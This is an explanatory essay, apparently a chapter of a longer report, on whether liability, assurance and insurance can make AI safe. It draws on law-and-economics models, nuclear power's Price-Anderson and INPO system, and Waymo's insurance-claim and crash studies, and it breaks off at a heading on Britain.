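# Can liability, assurance and insurance together make AI safe at scale?

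## How liability, assurance and insurance are meant to work, alone and together

Liability, assurance and insurance are three ways to make a company careful with something dangerous without a regulator having to write every safety rule. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Assurance is a check, by someone other than the people who built a system, that the system or its maker meets stated safety claims. It includes audits, evaluations and certification. Insurance is a contract in which an insurer promises to pay specified losses, up to a limit, in exchange for a premium. All three are much older than artificial intelligence, and drivers, boiler owners and nuclear operators have been subject to some mixture of them for decades.

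Liability, assurance and insurance are attractive for AI because governments may struggle to regulate it directly. Legislators and agencies understand the most capable systems less well than the companies that build them, and rules written in advance become outdated as the technology changes. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil (2026) says this is why a growing number of scholars and politicians want private bodies to do much of the governing. This approach would affect both frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and deployers, which use an AI system, usually built on someone else's model, in their own work or products.

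### What each mechanism needs

The two main forms of liability are negligence, where a company pays only if it was careless, and strict liability, where it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts consider what is customary in a trade when judging carelessness, but a company can follow custom and still be found careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Although this was common practice, the court found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one. They argue that the same reasoning already gives voluntary AI safety standards some legal force, since a court can use a published standard to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

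Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to a defendant who can pay. Tracing is hard when the defendant holds all the records. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies disclose so little about their testing and internal governance that outsiders can neither verify safety claims nor establish who should answer for a failure. Auditors and plaintiffs' lawyers therefore lack much the same information. Delay is another obstacle, because a responsible firm may no longer exist by the time people sue. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the mass lawsuits came decades later.

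For assurance to work, the checker needs enough access to the system and the company's conduct to find faults, and enough independence that it does not lose business by reporting them. Weil argues that a developer that chooses and pays its own certifier gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Underwriters Laboratories, the American body whose safety mark appears on billions of products, is an obvious counterexample, because its fees come from the manufacturers it tests. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down, and that it earned its authority in those years. Weil also argues that a dangerous toaster mostly threatens the people who buy it, so they want the mark to be reliable. By contrast, a company whose network a rogue AI model breaks into may never have bought anything from the developer.

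Steven Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes the same distinction between customers and strangers. Customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product, which gives the maker a motive for safety even if no case reaches court. Strangers don't buy the product, so they can't create this motive by paying less.

Insurance needs a risk that the insurer can observe and pool. Pooling means collecting premiums from many policyholders to cover the losses of a few. Insurers need to observe the risk because of moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care once somebody else bears the loss. Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest buyers want cover most and the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. The two are easy to confuse in data. Banks that joined a deposit insurance scheme in Kansas failed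 more often than banks that stayed out, but the figures could not show whether being insured had made them reckless or they had been more reckless to begin with.

Insurers have many ways to counter both. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists deductibles, which leave the policyholder some of the loss, and premiums set for each buyer's own risk. Insurers also inspect, refuse applicants, make cover conditional on safety practices, and contest claims from policyholders who broke the terms. Some also pay for safety research. Trout cites a study of American drivers in which selection and incentives both had an effect. Drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored.

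Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, argues that insurance can reduce harm only where a firm's incentives are already flawed, and only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. If firms were perfectly informed and courts worked perfectly, insurance could not improve safety, and this moral hazard might reduce it.

### A defendant that cannot pay

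The best-studied problem with liability is that nobody can collect more than the defendant has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens deterrence. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000, so liability gives them no reason to take the other $70,000 into account. A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. The term applies to rich companies as well as penniless individuals if the harm is large enough. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million, deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

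Let x be the cost of a firm's precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. Society does best when x + p(x)h is minimized. A firm that is liable for any harm it causes, but whose assets y are less than h, will minimize x + p(x)y instead. Because y is smaller than h, each reduction in the chance of an accident is worth less to the firm than to society. The firm therefore spends too little on precautions, and the fewer assets it has, the less it spends. It will also take up some activities it should avoid, because it expects to bear only part of their cost.

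Suppose a firm has $500 million available to pay claims and a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. Precautions costing $8 million a year would halve that chance. They would cut the expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size) from $20 million a year to $10 million, so society would be spending $8 million to save $10 million. Under strict liability the firm can lose at most $500 million, so the precautions would cut its own expected loss only from $10 million a year to $5 million. They would cost the firm more than they save it, so it doesn't take them.

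The firm also will not buy full insurance by choice. A fair premium, one that just covers the expected claims, is $20 million, while going without insurance costs the firm an expected $10 million. Half of the premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the victims. A firm that dislikes risk might pay something extra, but it is unlikely to pay double, and Shavell shows that even a risk-averse firm will buy no insurance if its assets are below some level.

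Weil would require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance but leave them exposed to part of the loss. Suppose instead, for simplicity, that the law required full cover and the insurer could see whether a firm had taken precautions. Precautions would lower the fair premium to $10 million. A firm that took them would pay $18 million in total, including their cost, compared with $20 million for a firm that didn't.

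But suppose the insurer cannot see the precautions and gives the same discount for a certificate, which a firm can get for $1 million by producing the right paperwork. A careless firm would buy the certificate and pay $11 million in total, including the $10 million premium. Its chance of an accident would stay at 2%, so the insurer would collect $10 million for a risk that costs $20 million a year.

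| Yearly cost, in $ millions | No precautions | Real precautions | Paper certificate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| To the firm, uninsured | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| To the firm, compulsory cover, insurer sees the precautions | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| To the firm, compulsory cover, insurer trusts the certificate | 20 | 18 | 11 |
| To the firm, compulsory cover, one price for all | 20 | 28 | 21 |

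The first and third rows are identical because a firm that pays a properly priced premium faces the same sums as society does, which is what makes compulsory insurance attractive. The fourth row differs from the third only in the cell that determines what the firm does.

The insurer may be slow to notice its mistake. A firm with a 2% yearly chance of an accident will get through ten years without one about 82% of the time. A firm with the 1% chance stated on its certificate will do so about 90% of the time. Ten years without an accident are nearly as likely either way, so the insurer can learn very little from them. If losses were frequent, as with car crashes, the insurer would learn from claims within a year or two that a certificate was worthless. When losses are rare and enormous, it has to rely on inspection, because the claims come too late.

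When the insurer charges everyone the same, as in the last row of the table, compulsory insurance can make accidents more likely. Suppose the precautions cost $4 million instead of $8 million. The uninsured firm now buys them, since they save it $5 million. If it must carry full cover at a flat price, the precautions save it nothing, so it drops them, and the yearly chance of an accident goes from 1% back up to 2%. Shavell makes this point with a utility that has $200 million of its own and must carry a $1 billion policy. The utility might have paid for extra inspections and better operator training to protect its own money, but may not bother once it is insured. An insurer can cheaply check that a safety device is in place, but it has a much harder time checking how well a company trains its people or how seriously its managers take a warning.

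In a later paper, Shavell finds a subtler version of the same problem. Paying for insurance leaves a person with less to lose in an accident, which weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $200,000 who could owe $1 million would lose everything in an accident, with or without a $500,000 policy, but if the premium was $30,000, they have only $170,000 left to lose. Shavell concludes that when insurers cannot observe care, it may be better to require a minimum level of assets than to require insurance. However, an asset requirement shuts out some firms that cannot meet the minimum but whose activity would have been worth its risks.

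The form of liability matters too. Under a negligence rule, the original uninsured firm would owe nothing after an accident if it had taken its $8 million precautions and a court accepted them as due care. It would therefore take them, because $8 million is less than the $10 million it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. On these numbers, negligence makes any firm with more than $400 million careful, while strict liability does so only for firms with more than $800 million, so strict liability is not always the tougher rule. But this result depends on the court knowing what due care was, which is hard when engineers themselves disagree about which precautions work.

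Shavell also considered other remedies, including direct safety regulation, prison, and making a parent company pay for its subsidiary, and found a defect in each. Regulation, for instance, is limited by what the regulator knows, and a firm that obeys the rules still does not pay for the harm its activity causes. Shavell remarked in a footnote that a combination would probably be best, but did not develop the idea.

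### What happened to drillers, fuel tanks and drivers

Texas provided a good test of the theory. From 2001 the state required oil and gas drillers to carry insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers set premiums by each driller's finances and safety record. If bankruptcy had been protecting small drillers from liability, the requirement should have changed mainly their behavior, and *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that it did. A chart in *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, shows that small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often after the law took effect, while large drillers broke them about as often as before. Violations fell partly because of better practice, but also because many small drillers cut production and those with the worst records left the business. Shavell's model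 predicts this too, since some of those firms should not have been drilling.

Michigan's petrol stations show how much the pricing matters. In the late 1980s federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to prove they could pay for a leak, either with a private policy of at least $1 million per occurrence or through a state fund. The typical state fund charged a flat fee of about $100 a tank, whether new fibreglass or old bare steel. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund, so owners had to buy private cover at prices that reflected the risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compared Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds. The share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to those neighbours, or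 over 3,000 leaks avoided in eight years, saving roughly $400 million.

This evidence is unusually strong because careful and careless owners did not sort themselves between the two systems, the problem that spoiled the Kansas bank figures. Every owner in a state with a subsidised fund used the fund, and every owner in Michigan lost it. But the evidence may apply less well to AI. Insurers worked mainly by giving owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks, and an underwriter can learn a tank's age and material from a form. Much of what makes an AI company safe or unsafe is harder to observe, like the operator training in Shavell's example.

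There is also evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) followed the American states from 1970 to 1998, as many of them adopted compulsory car insurance or no-fault laws, which reduce a driver's liability for an accident. They found that wider insurance led to more road deaths, and that no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6%. Researchers have disputed the second finding ever since, and Trout reads the wider literature on no-fault states as inconclusive about accident rates. The first finding is harder to dismiss, and it challenges the assumption that compulsory cover must improve safety.

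A firm can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose, or transfer the hazard to a firm that already is. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four American states between 1992 and 2023. The owner of a spent well has to seal it, typically for $20,000 to $180,000, but can avoid the cost by selling the well to a small operator, which may go bankrupt before sealing it. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed than wells that had not changed hands, and wells that small firms held or bought were the least likely to be sealed. Some of these sales have a legitimate purpose, since a small operator with low costs can keep an old well producing for longer. But making the owner pay for sealing still gives the original owner a reason to sell to a poorer firm.

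Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout took $20 billion as about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company and compared it with the developers' finances in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a loss of that size, while many of the start-ups plausibly could not, though the start-up figures quickly became outdated. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no company could pay for a disaster of that size.

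In any case, Trout doubts that the argument deserves its central place. Shavell's model describes a firm that cares only about the money it has now. Real firms also have future profits to protect, and their founders may be overconfident or desperate to beat a rival. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. This is only an intuition, but it points to a real gap. If haste and optimism make a developer careless, having to pay more after an accident may change little, and an insurer would have to change the developer's decisions beforehand.

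### Many policies, one cause

An insurer covers many firms, and its ability to pay their claims depends on whether they suffer losses separately or all at once.

An insurer with a thousand policyholders, each with a 1% chance this year of losing $10 million, expects ten losses, or $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, like house fires in different towns, the total will usually be close to $100 million and will exceed $200 million in fewer than two years in a thousand. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and keeps another $100 million in reserve will therefore almost certainly be able to pay the year's claims.

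If all thousand instead share the same weak point, either all of them fail or none does. Each still has a 1% chance of losing $10 million, so the expected total is still $100 million and a fair premium is still $100,000 each. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion. Its $200 million would then cover two cents of each dollar owed. Losses that strike many policyholders at once from one cause are called correlated losses, and pooling them gives little protection. A thousand deployers that run the same AI model may be much closer to this second group than to the first, even if they work in different industries and have no other connection to one another.

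Until the bad year comes, the insurer with correlated policies looks like the better business of the two, because it collects premiums and hardly ever pays a claim. A competitor that charged more to build up reserves would lose customers to it.

The insurance industry relies on most losses not happening at the same time. Trout puts the capital behind American property and casualty insurance at around $1.1 trillion and estimates very roughly, from premium income, that policies in force provide $30 trillion to $45 trillion of coverage. In a big enough catastrophe, the insurer is itself judgment-proof, as Weil concedes, and a loss it could never pay has little effect on the premium it charges. Private insurance can therefore price only the layer of harm that private capital can pay for. Above that layer there may be a backstop, a promise by government or an industry pool to pay what private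 insurers cannot. A backstop gets victims paid, but unless it charges for the risk, it repeats the mistake of Michigan's flat-fee fund on a larger scale.

### What to look for in the cases

When the mechanisms are combined, one may make up for what another lacks. Compulsory insurance provides money for damages that the defendant could not pay. An inspector can give an insurer information it could not otherwise get, and a lawsuit can force the release of documents that a voluntary audit never reached. In the case of fuel tanks, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) found that small firms escaped fines by declaring bankruptcy and ignored orders to manage their risks, and that insurance could produce the right level of care where fines and orders had failed.

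Failure can also spread from one mechanism to the next. The insurer of the firm with the paper certificate may have given many other firms the same discount for the same certificate, and so collected half the premiums it needed. If a shared flaw then brings all the claims at once, the insurer fails, and the victims are left with a judgment against a firm that has $500 million and owes $1 billion. If real precautions were cheap enough that the firm would have bought them had it been uninsured, the public is worse off than if insurance had not been required.

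An insurer loses money on harm only when the harm leads to a claim. It can reduce claims by making the client safer or by making the client harder to sue, and it will tend to do whichever is cheaper. Trout considers this the worst way insurance can fail as a regulator, and cites insurers that coach employers more on avoiding discrimination suits than on avoiding discrimination.

Oversight theatre consists of audits, certificates, reports or policies that give the appearance of control without changing behaviour or risk. The $1 million certificate is a pure example. A real one, according to research that Kierans and colleagues describe, was the supervision of Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance continued alongside "strategic overlooking" of unwelcome facts. The hiring-software case covers several scholarly theories of why audits become rituals.

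An audit's pass rate doesn't show whether the audit is theatre. An audit that no company has ever failed may be worthless, or every company may have fixed its problems before the auditor came, for fear of failing. To tell the difference, we need to know whether companies did anything differently because of the audit, and whether a bad result would have stopped a launch or lost them a sale, a discount or their insurance cover.

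The ten cases that follow fall into two groups. The first four are nuclear power, automated driving, cyber insurance and the financial crisis of 2008. They come first because the mechanisms operated for long enough, or failed badly enough, for outsiders to see what they did. The other six cover the same mechanisms as they are now used or proposed for AI: audits of hiring software, lawsuits over AI harms, outside reviews of frontier developers, the insurance market's response to AI, and the proposals for licensed private verifiers and for compulsory insurance. These six have short records, and the proposals have almost none, so much of the evidence about how they are likely to turn out has to come from the older cases.

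These ten cases were selected because each put one of the mechanisms under strain and left enough documents to reconstruct what happened. Disasters and celebrated successes leave far more documents than the thousands of ordinary audits and policies with middling results, so counting good and bad outcomes among the ten cannot show how often the mechanisms work. The cases are better evidence of the conditions under which a mechanism worked or failed, and readers can then ask whether AI meets those conditions.

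## Nuclear power: mutual liability, peer inspection and priced insurance

American nuclear power is the strongest case for combining liability, assurance and insurance. Reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents, inspect one another's plants, and buy cover from an insurer that reads the inspection results. Congress laid the groundwork in 1957 by limiting liability, but peer inspection began only after an accident in 1979.

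### The Price-Anderson Act, layer by layer

In the 1950s insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry can owe for a nuclear accident and ensures that money is available up to the cap. The Act also makes claims easier to win. The plant's operator is liable even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and victims need not prove that anyone was careless. Every ordinary US property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, which keeps the whole risk inside this one scheme.

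The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for an accident at a large reactor:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | about $750 million |
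| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | no fixed amount |

The first layer is conventional insurance, which only one pool of insurers sells. In 2025 the pool charged a site with a single reactor about $1.1 million on average, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

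The second layer consists of owners' promises to pay after an accident, wherever it happens, so it holds no money beforehand. The Act limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so owners could take more than six years to pay in full, and victims might have to wait for some of the money.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million. The other $9.5 billion is divided among 95 reactors, at $100 million each. The owner of a perfectly run reactor 2,000 miles away pays as much per reactor as the owner of the wrecked one. This is a weak penalty for carelessness, since a company with one reactor pays 1% of the harm it did, though it also loses the reactor. But the owners of the other 94 reactors pay 94% of the bill, which gives them a good reason to find out how well other companies run their plants. Constellation, the largest owner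 of American reactors, puts its share at about $3.5 billion in the *Commitments and Contingencies* note to its accounts, and it could owe that much for an accident at a plant it has no connection to.

No accident has yet required money from the second layer. The most expensive was Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979 and the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

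### Inspection by other owners

Liability and private insurance were in place for 22 years before Three Mile Island, but in that time the utilities set up no common system of inspection. After the accident, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards in addition to stricter government ones. By the end of that year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

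INPO describes its work in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has about 375 staff, many of them on loan from utilities, and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor has belonged to it continuously. A full review brings 18 to 25 experts to a plant, including people who do the same jobs elsewhere. A smaller team visits between full reviews, so each plant is visited roughly every two years. The teams examine maintenance, chemistry and fire protection, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. They also judge whether managers put safety first. The plant then gets a score from 1 (best) to 5.

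Shavell doubted that an insurer could easily judge training or management for itself. INPO checks both, and it gives its reports to the insurer.

That insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, meaning its policyholders own it. NEIL covers damage to the plant and the cost of cleaning it up, whereas Price-Anderson money goes to the public. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require this cover because it worried that an owner might not be able to afford the clean-up. Each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion of this cover, which only NEIL sells.

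### What a bad score costs

NEIL charges less to insure plants with top scores, but this discount probably motivates owners less than the risk of a shutdown. A large reactor sells about $1 million of electricity a day at $40 per megawatt-hour, so its owner has much more to lose from a shutdown than from a somewhat higher premium.

Embarrassment matters too. Around 2010, INPO's president met privately once a year with the chief executives of all the utilities and revealed every site's score. Most sites scored 1 or 2. An executive whose plant scored 4 had to explain why, there and then, to the people who would share the bill for a meltdown. A score of 5 meant a shutdown, and no plant had received that score since the late 1980s. A utility chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that the companies know they "sink or swim together" and that a call from INPO's head is returned at once.

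If an owner still does nothing, INPO takes the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. NEIL requires policyholders to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight from elsewhere. An owner that could do neither would risk losing its cover, and without cover it would be breaking an NRC rule. So INPO could in principle force a plant to close, even though it has no legal powers. Nobody has tested this, because no owner has ever left.

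INPO has used milder versions of this power. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

The best-known case is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was unhappy with the owner's response and sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but it was the NRC that ordered the plant to shut. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and by 1988 several top executives had lost their jobs. INPO had found the problem early, and its criticism helped to remove the people responsible, but years of private pressure had not fixed the plant.

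### How much safer, and because of whom?

INPO says the plants now run better than ever. The typical plant is available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows, and long unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer. But INPO also reports that emergency reactor shutdowns, known as scrams, rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and that its goal of halving the number of serious events from their 2021 level is proving hard to meet.

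These are INPO's own figures, but most of them count things that are difficult to hide, such as reactor shutdowns. They also partly make up for disasters being too rare to learn much from, because inspectors can learn from scrams, leaks and botched drills every month.

The figures are weaker evidence about the chance of a meltdown. American commercial plants have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island (about 100 reactors for 45 years) without another meltdown. Yet if the true chance were 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year, a record that clean would still occur about 5% of the time, and today's fleet would have a meltdown every 16 years or so. The record rules out a dreadful level of safety, but concluding more requires assuming that a plant with few small failures is also unlikely to have a huge one. This is plausible, but there have been alarming exceptions. In 2002 workers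 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors from the NRC and INPO had been visiting the plant throughout, and both bodies changed their inspections afterwards.

It is even harder to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Every owner joined, so there is no comparison group like Michigan's neighbours in the fuel-tank study. The NRC also became tougher on every owner at about the same time. Both bodies concentrated on training operators, and the NRC now accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes and uses operating data that INPO collects. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor that doesn't break down earns more. INPO probably helped, given what its inspectors found at Peach Bottom and how seriously executives seem to take its scores, but the trend doesn't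 show how much.

### Objections to the system

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because the industry doesn't have to pay for all the damage from the worst accidents it could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident in the United States, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether anyone paid the rest. Defenders reply that victims are better off with a guaranteed $16 billion than with an unlimited claim against a bankrupt utility.

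Both sides have a point, and the effect on safety depends on how rich the owner is. Bankruptcy would already limit a small utility's losses to far less than $16 billion, so the cap does little to weaken deterrence further. Without the Act, a company with $50 billion of assets could lose everything through an accident at one of its own plants. The Act limits its losses from public claims to its share of the pool, but it can lose that share through an accident at anyone's plant. Rich owners therefore have less reason to worry about their own plants and more reason to worry about other owners' plants. This trade makes sense only if owners can influence safety at those other plants, and for the first 22 years they had no organised way to do so.

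Where the government takes on all the liability, the law uses penalties to restore some of the deterrence. The Department of Energy pays all liability claims against the contractors that run its nuclear sites, but it can fine them for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules.

The pool also excludes reactors below 100 megawatts. The American company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Under the rules in force in early 2025, one policy of no more than $74 million would cover all six. Federal money would cover damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. The other reactor owners would owe nothing, so they would have less reason to care how well the plant was run.

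Secrecy is a more awkward problem, because INPO regards it as essential. Members may not pass its reports to outsiders and should avoid using them in lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would stop talking frankly if their words might end up in court or in the newspapers. This is probably true, but the secrecy also means that people living near a plant can't find out its score, and independent researchers can't easily test whether bad scores predict trouble. NEIL does see the reports, however, and if INPO learns that an owner has broken a federal rule and not reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

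Weil objects to companies paying their own inspector. Utilities do pay INPO, and their executives fill most of the seats on its board, but a utility cannot switch to a more lenient INPO, and the board members' companies have to pay if another company's plant melts down. Devanney, a blogger critical of the industry, argues instead that INPO is a bloated monopoly that never weighs the cost of safety, and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability premium. That comparison is roughly right, since $110 million spread over 94 operating reactors is about $1.2 million each. Whether that is too much depends on how many accidents INPO prevents, which is hard to measure.

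### Would it work for AI?

People who worry about AI disasters look to nuclear power as a model because a disaster in either industry could do more harm than any company can pay for. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance like that of nuclear operators. Kierans and colleagues call nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they studied. They point out that a nuclear operator with inadequate security remains liable for harm an intruder causes, and they would apply the same principle to AI developers whose models are misused.

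CSIS objects that the Price-Anderson Act is narrow. It covers roughly a hundred reactors in known places under a single regulator, and a reactor accident is a single local event that is easy to identify. Businesses, by contrast, have built AI into millions of processes in every part of the economy. One faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies that share no regulator, and someone would have to establish that the losses had the same cause.

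There are fewer frontier developers than INPO's 22 members, and CSIS concedes that much of the risk is concentrated in the models they make. Inspecting and insuring developers, rather than the businesses that use their models, would keep the number of companies manageable. Trout favours this approach, with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few large developers for catastrophes only. This answers CSIS's point about numbers, but it doesn't make losses any easier to trace or add up. The pool would also be so small that, with five developers, each would have to promise $3 billion to match what 95 reactors provide at $158 million each. If the developers trained their models in similar ways, one flaw might affect several of them at once.

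Cooperation would also be harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear utilities. In 1979 most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so one could lend its engineers to another without losing customers. In an AI version of INPO, OpenAI's engineers would spend weeks inside Anthropic, inspecting a direct competitor's most valuable secrets for weaknesses. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry's reputation. That gives developers some reason to care about one another's safety, but the utilities had the same reason before 1979 and did not act on it.

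This history also counts against Kierans and colleagues' suggestion that a cap on liability could encourage developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. Reactor owners had a cap from 1957, but they didn't start inspecting one another until an accident in 1979 frightened them into it. A legislature that wanted inspections before an accident would have to make them a condition of the cap.

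The nuclear system also depends on government regulation. INPO's threat to suspend an owner carries weight because NEIL might then withdraw its cover, which the NRC requires, and the NRC can close a plant. American frontier AI developers need no comparable licence to train or release a model. A developer that left an AI version of INPO could carry on as before, unless the law made membership or insurance a condition of doing business.

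## Automated vehicles: an AI system whose safety shows up in insurance claims

Car crashes are so common that insurers know roughly how many claims a million miles of ordinary driving produces, and they can compare a self-driving car's claims with that figure. Nuclear insurers can learn very little about meltdowns from claims, because there have been hardly any meltdowns. Because of this data on car crashes, driverless taxis are the use of AI where liability, assurance and insurance are most developed.

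The largest American operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now runs in 15 American cities. It owns the cars and its software drives them, so if one causes a crash, the victim knows whom to sue.

### Counting claims per mile

Insurers usually set a driver's premium from the past claims of similar drivers. Waymo (2022) argued that this method would not work for its cars, which had too few past collisions to learn from. It began a research project with Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), to find another way to judge the risk.

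The two companies counted third-party liability claims, in which someone else demands payment for an injury or property damage. Unlike crash counts, these claims partly reflect who was to blame. If a careless driver rear-ends a stationary Waymo, the crash involves a Waymo, but Waymo will not normally have to pay. For comparison, Swiss Re used more than 600,000 claims from 125 billion miles of human driving, adjusted for the zip codes where Waymo's cars drove.

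The first study, Waymo (2023), covered 3.8 million driverless miles. It reported no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for human drivers. That is only three property-damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 12 over the same distance. With so few claims, the true reduction could plausibly have been anything from about 30% to 95%.

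The second study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, was published in late 2024 and covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. It also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars that have features such as automatic braking, to check whether newer vehicles explained the difference. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

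The second study also depends on few claims. There were nine for property damage, where human drivers would have produced about 78, and two for injury, compared with about 26. The plausible range for the reduction in injury claims is therefore about 72% to 99%, though even a 72% reduction would be a large improvement.

Four of the six authors worked for Waymo and the other two for Swiss Re, so the study was not independent. Still, claims are harder for a company to hide than most safety data, because they come from outsiders who want to be paid. But injury claims can arrive years after a crash, so a recent count may be too low.

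### Newer and more independent figures

The newest figures cover crashes rather than insurance claims. Waymo compares its record over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did its own study of crashes between 2021 and 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police.

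| Study | Driverless miles | What it counted | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Swiss Re study | 3.8 million | Liability claims | 76% for property damage; no injury claims |
| Second Swiss Re study | 25.3 million | Liability claims | 88% for property damage; 92% for injury |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% for all crashes; 81% for injury crashes |
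| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes reported to regulators | 82% for injury crashes; 95% for serious injury or death |

All four studies favour Waymo, but the size of its advantage depends on the comparison. In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different things over different periods. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. This adjustment is reasonable but makes a large difference. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix.

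IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Federal rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily disclosed its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, but the federal data don't show whether that number was high for the distance they drove.

Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that an American insurers' association also wants more data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members charge differently for automated miles. Claims have been a good measure of how safely Waymo drives, but there is little sign so far that insurance prices have made it drive more safely.

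### Britain makes the insurer pay first

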